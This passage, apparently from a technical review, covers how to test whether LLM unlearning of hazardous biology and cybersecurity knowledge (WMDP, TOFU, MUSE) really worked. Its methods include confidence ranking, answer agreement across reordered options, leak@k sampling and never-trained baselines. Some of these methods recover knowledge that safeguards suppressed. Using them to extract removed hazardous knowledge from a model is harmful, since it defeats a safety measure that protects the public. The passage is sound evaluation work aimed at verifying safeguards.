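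The result is weaker evidence about whether surviving facts rank near the top, because the entropy limit is fixed while unlearning can lower the model's confidence in everything. In one example that shows the difference, the target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto.

| Fact | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.110 | 0.441 |
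| B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties | 0.134 | 0.512 |
| B+H Architects created Brookfield Place | 0.252 | 1.127 |

Unlearning raised the target's entropy above the 1-bit limit, but the other two facts stayed below it, and the rating model could still infer the target from them. All three entropies rose about fourfold, and the facts kept the same order. A limit of 0.4 bits would have excluded all three after unlearning, even though two were still much more certain than the third. Surviving facts can therefore fail a fixed confidence test but still come first when we sort by confidence.

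The experiment measures how confidently a model accepts a true statement, whereas a WMDP test compares right and wrong answers. Many of the models in the experiment had also forgotten little. When the researchers used plain sentences for unlearning, the Llama model's best score on the target facts alone was only 0.211, where 1 would mean complete success.

### Calibration after unlearning

Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, measured the confidence of unlearned models directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and then made it forget some of those authors. They tested it with four-option questions and used the probability of the chosen option as its confidence. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) when the model had to forget 1% of the authors.

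| Model | Accuracy, forgotten | ECE, forgotten | Accuracy, retained | ECE, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on TOFU | 27.5% | 0.435 | 26.3% | 0.519 |
| Trained on all authors | 67.5% | 0.174 | 68.3% | 0.040 |
| Trained only on the authors to keep | 55.0% | 0.212 | 66.3% | 0.047 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.0% | 0.266 | 57.9% | 0.032 |
| Gradient difference | 42.5% | 0.239 | 59.1% | 0.026 |
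| NPO | 40.0% | 0.245 | 58.2% | 0.029 |

Shukla and Modi's unlearned models stay well calibrated, as the paper emphasises, but only for the authors they were meant to remember. For the forgotten authors, calibration error rose from 0.174 to about 0.21–0.27, depending on the method. Even this increase is uncertain, because the accuracy figures are consistent with a forgotten set of just 40 questions. With 40 answers spread evenly over ten confidence groups, a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of 0.15 to 0.2 by chance alone.

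The model that was never trained on the forgotten authors answered 22 of the 40 questions about them correctly (55%), so it must have been possible to guess many of the answers. The models unlearned by gradient ascent and NPO answered only 16 correctly (40%). Although this is above the 25% expected from random guessing, these models may have begun to avoid correct answers instead of merely lacking the knowledge. The six-question gap could also be due to luck.

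Calibration error doesn't measure ranking, so these values are compatible with any AUROC. Shukla and Modi also calculated the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the options. It depends partly on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better, and a model that gave each option 25% would score 0.75. After gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, models scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the forgotten authors, so the models' probabilities were only slightly more useful than an even split. However, overconfidence also worsens the Brier score, so models with these scores could still rank their answers well.

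Shukla and Modi mainly wanted to know whether well-calibrated models answer for good reasons. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) had found that a lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean a model makes its decisions more reliably. To test this after unlearning, Shukla and Modi counted answers that depended on words associated with a particular option across the whole dataset. For gradient ascent, the share of such answers rose from 85.0% to 87.5% on the retained authors but fell from 87.5% to 82.5% on the forgotten ones. These changes are too small and inconsistent to show that unlearning made the models rely more on shortcuts.

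### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have sorted an unlearned model's WMDP answers by confidence and reported the AUROC or the accuracy of the most confident ones. Testers who did this and also saved the original model's scores could check whether the original model's confidence predicts which facts survive unlearning. If they split the biology questions into quarters by that confidence, each quarter would have about 318, and a guesser's accuracy in each would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

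If unlearning removes some facts and leaves others, the unlearned model's most confident answers would be well above 25% accurate, provided the surviving facts kept their high confidence. The correct option would appear equally often at ranks two, three and four. If gradient ascent stopped early, most of the surviving facts should be in the quarter of questions on which the original model was most confident. Fewer should be there after CALIBURN, and the facts that survive RMU might have little relation to the original confidence.

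If unlearning flattened the order, accuracy would be close to 25% in all four quarters and at every level of the unlearned model's own confidence. The AUROC would usually be between 0.46 and 0.54, and the correct option would appear at each rank about 318 times.

After reversal, accuracy would be lowest on questions that the original model had answered correctly, and the correct option would rank last more often than chance. The AUROC could be high or low, so testers would need the ranks to interpret it. They could also use the ranks to detect a mixture in which surviving and reversed answers cancel out. If 5% of the facts survived and 15% were reversed, the biology score would be 25%, but the correct option would rank last on about 446 questions instead of the 318 expected by chance.

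## Agreement across repeated, reordered and reworded questions

Letter probabilities are not always available or trustworthy. Many company interfaces return only text, and unlearning can distort the probabilities. After gradient ascent or NPO, Gu and colleagues found that models answering WMDP questions put nearly all the probability for the first token on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones. A tester can instead ask each question several times and use agreement as the confidence score:

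agreement = (times the most common answer appears) / (times the question is asked)

There are several ways to ask again:

- Repeated sampling: use the same prompt each time, with some randomness in the model's output.
- Reordering: change the order of the options and compare the content of the picks, ignoring the letters.
- Rewording: change the wording of the question or options but keep the meaning.

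Repeated sampling adds the least information. If a model chooses each answer letter with probability p, two samples agree with probability Σp², which is 45% for probabilities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02, and 25% when all four are equal. The agreement rate estimates how concentrated the probabilities are. This is useful when an interface hides the probabilities, but if unlearning has distorted them, the agreement rate is distorted too.

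Sampling settings alone can also produce agreement. Top-p limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. If the four answer letters hold all the probability, the top one has at least 25%, so a top-p of 0.2 leaves only that letter. Repeated samples then agree perfectly on every question, even if the model has almost no preference.

Reordering the options changes the prompt each time, so testers can distinguish a preference for an option's content from a preference for its position. Rewording tests whether the answer depends on particular phrases. Testers who reword a question should also reorder its options, because a model that always answers A would give the same answer under every rewording.

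### How often guesses agree

Four cyclic orders (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) place each option once under each letter. If a model guesses independently each time, each of its last three picks matches the first with probability 1/4, so it picks the same option all four times with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, it would do this about 20 times and be right in about 5 of them.

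A model that always says A picks a different answer in each of the four orderings, so its answers are never unanimous. A weaker letter preference also reduces unanimity. If a guesser chooses the letters with probabilities a, b, c and d, its answers are unanimous with probability 4abcd, which is largest when all four probabilities are 1/4.

The next table compares a guesser with the model that knows 51 answers (4%), picks those in every order and guesses at the rest.

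| Most common answer appears in | Guesser: questions | Guesser: right | 4% model: questions | 4% model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 orders | 20 | 5 | 70 | 80% |
| 3 of 4 | 239 | 60 | 229 | 25% |
| 2 of 4 | 895 | 224 | 859 | 25% |
| 1 of 4 | 119 | 30 | 115 | 25% |

The model scores 28% overall, but the few answers it gives in all four orders are 80% accurate. Also accepting answers it gives in only three would add 229 guesses and lower accuracy to 38%.

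A real model's guesses are not independent across repetitions. A model that always picks the longest option would give unanimous answers to nearly every question, even if it had learned no biology. If option length is unrelated to the right answer, those unanimous answers will be right only 25% of the time. The number of unanimous answers therefore measures how consistently a model chooses, and only their accuracy can show whether its choices are related to the right answers.

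Chen and colleagues could check this with data from their test of four such orders. The average accuracy they reported doesn't show whether the correct answers were to the same questions each time. Independent guessing would give the same answer in all four orders on about two of their 120 questions.

### Majority voting

Majority voting takes the most common answer as the final one, and its share of the votes can serve as a confidence score. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, tested voting on 100 school maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small ordinary model. The model's most likely response was right on 58 problems, and the most common of four sampled answers was right on 62. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). At least one of the four samples was right on 79 problems, but the vote didn't select the right answer on 17 of them.

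Kaliaperumal then trained a classifier to predict whether each vote was right. It used seven features, including the winning answer's share of the votes, the number of different answers and the length of the responses. Of the 50 answers with the highest predicted confidence, 47 were right, compared with 15 of the other 50. The AUROC was 0.833.

This is a good result for a small model, but it doesn't show how well vote share could work alone. Kaliaperumal also designed the analysis after seeing which answers were right, and calls it exploratory. The classifier made each prediction without using that problem's label, but it needed labelled answers to the other problems.

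Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right in maths than on a four-option test, because two wrong calculations seldom give the same number, while two random picks from four options match a quarter of the time. Voting can improve maths answers because different lines of reasoning can reach the same result. When the model answers with a single letter, repeated samples converge on the letter that already had the highest probability, so voting doesn't improve forced-choice accuracy. Voting across reordered options can improve it by averaging out the model's preferences for particular letters.

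### At least one success in k tries

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, asked whether a forgotten answer appears anywhere among k samples. Each response gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the forgotten answer, and the measure is the expected value of the highest score:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

If each response is either right or wrong, and c of n responses are right, the estimate for one question is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The researchers sampled 200 responses per question and tested values of k up to 128.

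A score that counts a question as correct if any of k answers is right needs a baseline, because it rises with k even when the model guesses at random. On a four-option question, 20 random guesses include the right option with probability 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. A user also can't tell from those guesses which option is right.

The tests on TOFU's invented authors do include a suitable baseline, a model trained without those authors. The researchers used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and asked 400 questions about the authors it was meant to forget. Another language model judged whether each response implied the right answer. In the table, BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that prioritizes forgetting, and RULE is the researchers' own method, which repeatedly samples leaked answers and adds them to the forget set.

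| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all authors | 28.8% | 40.7% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Trained without the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 23.6% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 36.7% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 29.3% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 16.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

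The model that never saw the forgotten authors still reached 62.2% at k = 128. Some questions must be guessable, and grading errors accumulate over many tries. If a grader wrongly accepted 1% of responses, it would find a leak on 72% of questions after 128 tries. NPO's 74.5% is therefore only 12 points above what a model can score without learning the facts, and BLUR-NPO is below that baseline at every k. RULE's 4.1% is so far below it that the model may have learned to avoid plausible answers, including ones it could have guessed.

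These numbers also show how often right answers repeat. If L₁ and L₂ are the values at k = 1 and k = 2, the probability that a second sample is right, given that the first was, is (2L₁ − L₂) / L₁. This is 58% after NPO, much higher than the average of 20.6%, so the right answers are concentrated in certain questions. But it is 60% for the model trained without the forgotten authors, so a repeated right answer can be a stable guess about an author the model never learned about.

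Reisizadeh and colleagues report that one model answered 19% of the questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token. On those questions, 62.4% of its random samples were also correct, compared with 10.7% on the rest. To use agreement as a confidence score, we would also need to know how often the wrong answers repeat, which these figures don't include.

The second benchmark, MUSE, uses 100 questions about BBC news articles and scores responses by their word overlap with a short reference answer. For a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after NPO, the score rose from 0.23 at k = 1 to 0.94 at k = 128. The original model's score rose from 0.38 to 0.97. One question is which number replaced bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model trained without the article also produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples.

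The researchers tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology after RMU and after NPO. When sampling was random enough, the RMU model's score rose with k, as a guesser's would. The multiple-choice rise alone is weak evidence of residual knowledge because no version of Zephyr trained without the hazardous material is available for comparison. The RMU model's score also rose when it wrote its answers without seeing the options. This is stronger evidence because such answers are harder to guess, but it still needs a baseline for grading errors.

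The NPO model scored 26%, close to chance, at every k and every sampling setting. The score can stay flat only if the model gets each question right nearly every time or almost never, which could happen if it always chose the same letter. Leak@k makes this model look far safer than a guesser, but the flat score doesn't show that it has less knowledge.

### All 24 orders

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested a model on ten questions about claims from research papers, presenting each question's four options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 227 of the 240 variants correctly before unlearning (94.6%) and 114 afterwards (47.5%).

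Whether those 114 successes cluster in a few questions is unknown, because Paul and colleagues give only the totals. Very different patterns would produce the same total:

- The model knows three answers in every order and guesses at the other seven. This gives 3 × 24 + 7 × 6 = 114 right answers on average.
- The model gets every question right in 11 or 12 of its 24 orders.

In the first case, agreement would identify three reliable answers. In the second, no question would have high agreement, but voting would still choose the right option on all ten questions if the wrong picks were spread evenly over the other three options. If the wrong picks all went to the same option, voting could fail on most of the questions.

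The 240 variants come from only ten questions, so the 47.5% figure is much less precise than an estimate from 240 separate questions. The ten questions may also be unrepresentative. The error rate in the 24-order test was 52.5%, while in separate results for three unlearning methods on computer-science claims, the highest error rate on multiple-choice questions used for unlearning was 15.2%. The researchers may have used a stronger method for the 24-order test or chosen questions that unlearning affected more.

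### When the wording changes

Paul and colleagues also tested whether forgetting carries over to other questions about the same claim. They wrote up to eight questions per claim in four formats, split them into two sets, and used only one set for unlearning. For OLMo-3-7B on computer-science claims, gradient difference lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 58.2% on the set used for unlearning, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other set.

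A model may answer inconsistently across wordings even when it still knows a fact. If unlearning suppresses the answer under one wording but not another, a tester who keeps only unanimous answers will discard that fact. Unanimity is most useful for finding reliable answers, and disagreement is poor evidence that the model has forgotten.

Another possible explanation for part of the difference is that unlearning made the model answer "False" more often. On true-or-false questions, the unlearned model got 68 of 101 wrong in the first set and none of 101 in the second. In the one published pair of these questions, the first statement is true and the second is an altered, false version. If the researchers divided the sets this way, answering "False" more often would produce the same pattern. The difference was smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the model got 21 of 138 wrong in the first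 set and 9 of 138 in the second.

A change of format can matter even more than a change of wording. Gu and colleagues presented their questions with the extra "I don't know" option, E, in seven formats that differed in details such as line breaks and option labels. Llama-3-8B, after a variant of NPO, chose E 57.14% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 49.49 points. A model that chose E on every question in four formats and on none in the other three would produce these values. It would be fully consistent in choosing or avoiding E within each format, but its answer to every question would change between the two groups of formats.

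The scoring method also affects how often a model seems to say it doesn't know. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full option texts and found that Zephyr-7B chose "I don't know" on 62.5% of biology questions after RMU. Gu and colleagues asked for a letter and found a rate of 8.8%. Testers should count agreement on "I don't know" separately from agreement on an answer, since a model could choose "I don't know" every time under one method and seldom under another.

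### Asking the model to reconsider

Gu and colleagues also measured consistency by asking each multiple-choice question twice. The second time, they presented the model's first answer as an option that someone had chosen, and asked the model which answer it thought was correct. The score is the share of answers that stayed the same.

The model's earlier answer is in its context, so this is not an independent repeat. A model that tends to agree with suggestions would score highly even without a stable preference, and one that tends to change its answer when prompted this way would score poorly. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B. ReVa is the researchers' method, which pushes a chosen layer's activations towards a state associated with refusing. They designed it for use after RMU but also tested it alone.

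| Model | WMDP biology accuracy | Picks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| ReVa alone, layer 15 | 64.5% | 30.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa at layer 18 | 30.6% | 36.4% |
| RMU, then ReVa at layer 21 | 31.1% | 55.0% |

Applying ReVa alone left accuracy almost unchanged but cut consistency by nearly two-thirds. The last model was far less accurate but more consistent. Average consistency is thus a poor guide to a model's knowledge. Consistency could still identify the right answers within one model, but checking this would require separate consistency rates for right and wrong picks.

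Refusals can also be unstable. One model, unlearned with RMU and then trained to say "I don't know", refused 63.4% of open questions. When asked whether it was sure it didn't know, it still refused on only 26.2% of all questions. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could answer the others correctly.

### Consistent errors

The main objection to using agreement as a confidence score is that a model can be consistently wrong. The original Llama-3-8B kept all its picks in Gu and colleagues' second round, but its accuracy on the standard four-option test was only 71.1%, so many of those picks must have been wrong.

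Unlearning can itself add stable errors. In examples that Paul and colleagues chose to illustrate forgetting, models unlearned with five different methods gave the same wrong answer. One question asks how a ranking of job skills changes when each skill's score is multiplied by a measure of its rarity. Specialised skills move up, but all five models chose the option saying that generic skills do. Agreement among unlearned versions of a model is therefore also weak evidence, since they share the same original and may have learned to avoid the same answers.

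A modest number of stable errors can make unanimous answers much less accurate. Suppose the model that knows 51 biology answers also picks the same wrong option in every order on 100 other questions. It would then have about 168 unanimous answers, of which 33% would be correct instead of 80%. Asking more often, or in all 24 orders, would remove more guesses that agree by chance but none of these errors.

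Testers who have the answer key can detect the problem by measuring accuracy among the unanimous answers. On a balanced test, accuracy well above 25% means the stable preferences carry information about the right answers, while accuracy well below 25% means the model consistently avoids them. Accuracy near 25% could mean that the preferences are unrelated to the truth, or that knowledge and consistent errors cancel out.

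Changing the questions can help explain why a model's accuracy is high. Rewriting the options should change the model's pick if it chose by length or phrasing, but not if it knows the fact. Testers can also present a statement and its opposite as separate true-or-false questions. A model that answers "False" to both contradicts itself, even though it gives the same answer each time.

If the unlearned model and the original consistently choose the same wrong option, the error probably predates unlearning. If the original consistently chose the right option instead, unlearning probably caused the error. Consistent right answers are best compared with those of a model that never learned the facts, as on TOFU, because only answers that such a model can't give are clear evidence of residual knowledge.

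## False signs of residual knowledge and the controls that remove them

An unlearned model's most confident answers can be far more than 25% accurate even if no hazardous knowledge survived. The model may be answering harmless questions in the test, or using clues in the wording of the options. Conversely, a strong preference for one letter or an unsuitable scoring method can hide knowledge the model still has.

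### Preference for one letter

Unlearning can damage a model so badly that it chooses the same letter on every question. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results that suggest this happened to Zephyr-7B. Their forgetting score, where higher is better, is apparently one minus accuracy. Gradient ascent and gradient difference both scored 0.7596 on WMDP biology, and both left the model with 0.2689 accuracy on MMLU. On cybersecurity, these two methods and a third all scored 0.7534.

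Models that guessed independently would seldom have scores that match to four decimal places on one test, let alone on several. A simpler explanation is that the models all chose the same letter for every question. Each model's accuracy would then be the share of questions with that letter as the answer, 306 of 1,273 in biology and 490 of 1,987 in cybersecurity. The scoring program could also cause this. If a broken model gives all four letters the same score, a program that breaks ties by taking the first option will record A every time.

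If a model always picks A, its forgetting score depends only on how often A is the right answer. If A is correct on 24% of questions, the score is 76%. Moving every right answer to B, C or D would raise the score to 100%, and moving them all to A would lower it to zero, without any change to the model.

A letter preference can also hide knowledge. Suppose a model adds 3 points to the score of whichever option is at A, and 2 points to the correct option wherever it is:

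| Correct option at | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Pick | Gap to runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, right | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | A, wrong | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | A, wrong | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | A, wrong | 1 |

This model scores 25% on a balanced test, although it has information about every answer. Checking whether its answers stay the same when the options are reordered would not detect this knowledge, but measuring the gap between its top two option scores would. The gap is 5 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one, so ranking answers by the gap gives an AUROC of 1, and the most confident quarter of the answers are all correct.

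Testers can remove the position preference by showing each question in four cyclic orders and averaging each option's score over the four positions. In the example, the correct option averages 2.75 points and each wrong option 0.75, so accuracy rises to 100%. A real preference may vary with the question, and averaging would then remove only part of it.

Rotation also prevents the false positives that an unbalanced answer key can cause, even when the imbalance is only within one topic.

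### Letters, answer texts and written replies

The same model can pass one test of forgetting and fail another because the tests score its answers differently. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare two common methods. Letter scoring is the usual WMDP method. Text scoring shows the model only the question, and takes the option a with the highest value of

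(1 / |a|) × log P(a | question)

where |a| is the option's length in tokens. Without the division, longer options would nearly always lose, since each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text.

Dividing by length can cause the opposite problem and favor long options, because the later words of a long phrase are often easy to predict. Suppose a model is asked for the largest planet. It assigns a total log-probability of −3 to "Jupiter", which is two tokens long, and −6 to a wrong option, "the planet with the brightest rings", which is six. Text scoring picks the wrong option because it averages −1 per token against −1.5 for "Jupiter", even though the whole phrase is about 20 times less probable. Testers can check for this by measuring each option's log-probability without the question and subtracting it from the log-probability with the question.

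Feng and colleagues compared the original Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO, using the first 100 questions in each WMDP subject. They counted a success if a short enough piece of added text led the model to the correct answer. The result depended on what they accepted as an answer:

| What counted as correct | RMU, compared with the original | NPO, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
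| The right letter beats the other three letters | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
| The right letter beats every other token | Far fewer | Far fewer |
| The model writes the text of the right answer | Fewer in biology and cybersecurity | More, in most cases |

The first two rows differ because another token can overtake all four letters without changing their order, as in the earlier softmax example. A tester who required the right letter to beat every token would conclude that both methods had worked well, even though comparing only the letters would show little change.

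The last row is stranger, since NPO is unlikely to have taught the model any biology. It may instead have made the model easier to steer towards any given text. If so, a higher success rate in this format doesn't mean the model knows more.

Each format also needs its own chance level. In another test by Feng and colleagues on WMDP biology, the same kind of added text gave 53.9% accuracy when they scored the model's answer letter and 26.3% when they checked what it wrote. If the model chooses from four visible options, 26.3% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. If it has to produce the answer without seeing any options, guessing would score close to zero, so 26.3% would indicate considerable knowledge.

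Confidence ranking could separate right answers from wrong ones under one scoring method but not another. If the most confident answers are accurate under both letter and text scoring, the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of either method. If they are accurate only under letter scoring, the model may recognise the right option among the alternatives but be unable to produce it, or the visible options may contain a clue.

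Fluent written replies can also be mistaken for knowledge. Liao and colleagues asked unlearned models the same biology questions in two languages. The English replies were strings of symbols or fragments of words, while the replies to questions in the other language were fluent. The researchers concluded that the original knowledge had come back, but the replies they print show only that the models could write sentences again. One responds to a question about bacteria with a story about a surgical patient, and another responds to a question about laboratory equipment with an account of mental health law in New York.

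To avoid this mistake, graders need to compare each reply with the correct answer and ignore how fluent the reply is. They can also ask the model to explain its most confident picks and have an expert judge the explanations without knowing which model wrote them. A correct choice with a wrong explanation may be a lucky guess, or it may reflect knowledge that the model can use to choose an option but not to write an explanation.

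### Harmless questions

Some WMDP questions test knowledge that is not dangerous. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, rated 128 of the cybersecurity questions by hand and judged 20 harmless. These tend to cover basic computing, such as how to change a file's permissions.

An unlearned model should still be able to answer such questions, so a perfect method would leave its score above 25%. Gemma 2 9B, the model they tested, scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed at the other 108, it would score

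(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 = 30%

The harmless questions are easier than average, so the model's accuracy on them could be higher. If it answered them all correctly, its total score would be 37%, the same score Easley and Farquhar report for their own unlearning method.

Applying the same calculation to the first RMU results, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, gives a surprisingly close match:

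| Model | Cybersecurity before unlearning | Expected if only harmless knowledge survives | Measured after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% | 28.0% | 28.2% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% | 29.2% | 30.8% |

The 85 or so answers that Zephyr-7B seemed to retain after RMU, by the earlier estimate, could therefore all be answers to harmless questions. The match could also be a coincidence, since RMU may have removed some harmless knowledge and left enough hazardous knowledge to produce the same average score. The sample contained 20 harmless questions out of 128, so their true share could plausibly be from 10% to 23%, which would put the expected score for Zephyr-7B between 27.0% and 29.3%.

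Harmless questions could also produce a strong confidence signal. In the next table, 15.6% of questions are harmless, and the model is most confident on those. In the first two rows, it guesses on all the others. The third row repeats the earlier example of a model with a little hazardous knowledge.

| What the model knows | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of the top 10% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions, at 58% accuracy | 30% | 58% | 0.60 |
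| Harmless questions, all of them | 37% | 100% | 0.71 |
| 4% of the answers, all hazardous | 28% | 55% | 0.57 |

The two models with no hazardous knowledge appear more hazardous on every measure than the one that has some. A high AUROC on WMDP cybersecurity is therefore hard to interpret until someone has read the questions ranked highest by confidence.

The control is to rate how hazardous each question is before looking at any model's answers, then calculate the AUROC and selective accuracy for the hazardous questions alone. Because the ratings are judgements, at least two experts should make them independently. The harmless questions can still be used to check the confidence score. If a model answers many of them correctly but its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, the score may be a poor one, and finding no separation on the hazardous questions would be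 weak evidence that the model lacks hazardous knowledge.

### Questions that the forget texts don't cover

Unlearning WMDP topics from related texts assumes that these texts contain what the questions test. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *SHRED* by searching the forget texts for every uncommon word of seven or more characters from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

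A matching word doesn't mean that the text teaches the answer. Hu and colleagues read five of the cybersecurity matches and found a real connection in only one; in the other four, the shared word was unrelated to the question. One of those four questions asks for the output of a short program, which the model would have to work out rather than remember. From this sample, the researchers estimate that the forget texts teach the answers to about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions, although one fifth of the 46.1% that matched is closer to 9%. Five questions are too few for a firm estimate, since the sample is compatible with anything from below 1% to 33%.

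The researchers call 46.1% an upper bound, but their search could also miss real connections. It matches only long words, so it would miss a correct answer made up only of short words, numbers or abbreviations, even if the texts explain that answer in detail. The biology figure is just as hard to interpret, because long technical words are common in research papers and the researchers didn't inspect any of the biology matches.

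Even so, the result suggests why unlearning methods differ so much on cybersecurity. SHRED lowers the probability of the least predictable words in the forget texts and leaves the rest alone, and it reduced cybersecurity accuracy by only about 3–5 percentage points. RMU disrupts the model's processing of the whole subject, so it can affect questions whose answers never appeared in the forget texts. Hu and colleagues conclude that a larger drop in accuracy can come from removing knowledge or from damaging the model's broader ability in the subject.

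In confidence ranking, "residual" knowledge can mean either knowledge from the forget texts that the method failed to remove or any hazardous knowledge the model still has. Suppose a model is still right on its most confident answers, and none of them appear in the forget texts. The method has removed what it was trained to remove, so the result is only weak evidence against it. But the knowledge may still be dangerous, and a user would get the same answers whatever text the model had learned them from. Testers can report both kinds by marking whether each question is hazardous and whether the forget texts contain its answer.

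### Clues in the wording

A model can sometimes find the right option without knowing the subject. The correct option may be longer or more carefully qualified than the others, or it may repeat a word from the question. These shortcuts will probably still work after unlearning, because they depend on general language ability, which developers try to preserve.

The effect can be large. Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B, with no training on TOFU's invented authors, correctly answered well over 63% of the multiple-choice questions about them. One question is about how a novelist uses her Chilean background. In one option, she draws on Chile's history and culture. The other five mention Italian, Japanese, Egyptian, Russian or Australian influences, and several describe those influences as mistaken. Easley and Farquhar removed all questions of this kind before testing their own method.

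Models can also learn such clues from a few examples. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it should not have been able to learn facts about authors it hadn't seen. They attribute the rise to misleading patterns shared across the questions. There were ten questions about each author, so unless the researchers kept each author's questions together, part of the rise could also come from facts about authors who appeared in both the training questions and the remaining ones.

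In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) address the problem in WMDP itself. They prepared a "robust" subset of the biology questions to limit the use of shortcuts, and a set of cloze questions, in which the model completes a text instead of choosing a letter. The model cannot compare the options in the cloze format, but an answer can still score well because its wording is common.

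Testers can check whether the answer options contain clues by hiding the question and showing only the options. Accuracy should be about 25% if there are no clues. They should also check accuracy on just the questions the model answered most confidently in the full test. Suppose a model is right on 50% of its 127 most confident biology answers, and still right on 45% of those questions when it sees only the options. Most of its apparent knowledge then comes from clues in the options.

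Deleting every question that the model being tested gets right from the options alone can bias the test. If a model ignores the question and always picks the longest option, this removes every question it would get right, so its accuracy on the rest is zero. Someone might mistake that score for excellent forgetting, or for a sign that the model avoids correct answers. It is safer to use several other models to choose which questions to delete, and to give every model in the comparison the same reduced test.

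An options-only test also misses clues that depend on the question. In the example of the Chilean novelist, the strongest clue is that one option matches the country in the question. Using this clue requires both the question and the options, but no knowledge of the novelist.

### A model that never learned the material

A model trained without the hazardous material can use all these clues, because it has the same general knowledge and language ability as the original. Its score therefore includes whatever harmless questions, option wording and ordinary reasoning contribute. If O, U and N are the accuracies of the original, unlearned and never-trained models, the share of the original's advantage that survives unlearning is

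(U − N) / (O − N)

Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on biology before RMU and 31.2% after it. Setting N to 25% gives a share of about 16%, the same one-sixth as in the earlier estimate. If a never-trained version scored 30%, the share would be less than 4%, and luck could easily explain the 1.2-point gap between that score and the 31.2%. Without such a version, we can't tell from the published scores which estimate is closer.

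The same comparison works for confidence. If the most confident 10% of answers are 55% accurate for both the unlearned and the never-trained model, their higher accuracy is not evidence of residual knowledge. If they are 55% accurate for the unlearned model and 30% accurate for the never-trained model, most explanations that don't involve the removed material become unlikely.

Comparison with a model never trained on the material can also show that a score is too low. Hu and colleagues tested models with questions about chapters from the Harry Potter books. A Llama 2 model trained without those chapters gave the right answers an average probability of 0.289, compared with 0.594 for the model trained on them. The RMU version gave them 0.002, but it also gave 0.000 to answers it was supposed to keep, so its low score reflects damage to the model more than successful forgetting.

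Some tests for residual knowledge also add knowledge, and researchers can measure how much by running the same test on a model that never learned the material. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues briefly trained several models on the same 40 questions about TOFU's authors. The average probability of the right answers rose by 0.05 in the model that had never learned about the authors, by 0.47 in the NPO model and by 0.67 in the RMU model. New learning can explain only a small part of the larger increases, so the unlearned models must have retained something that helped them recover.

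Feng and colleagues argue that tests should add as little information as possible. Sorting by confidence adds very little. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so the full answer key for the 1,273 biology questions would take 2,546 bits, while a rule such as "always choose the model's second-ranked option" takes only 2 bits in total. Worked examples in the prompt could add much more. O'Brien and colleagues found that models without hazardous knowledge could still use such information when it was in the prompt.

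The models from *Deep Ignorance* are the closest thing available to a proper baseline for WMDP biology. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with the same design but different filters on the training text. The filters rely on key terms that another language model extracted from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. The strict filter removed every document with enough of these terms, 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents, and only 4.96% were removed and replaced.

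The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. They have released the models, including versions with safeguards added after training. One safeguard, circuit breaking, has a similar purpose to RMU. It trains the model so that its activations for harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. A tester could therefore use existing models to compare the confidence rankings of an original model, a version with its hazardous knowledge suppressed and a version that never had that knowledge.

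This baseline has limits:

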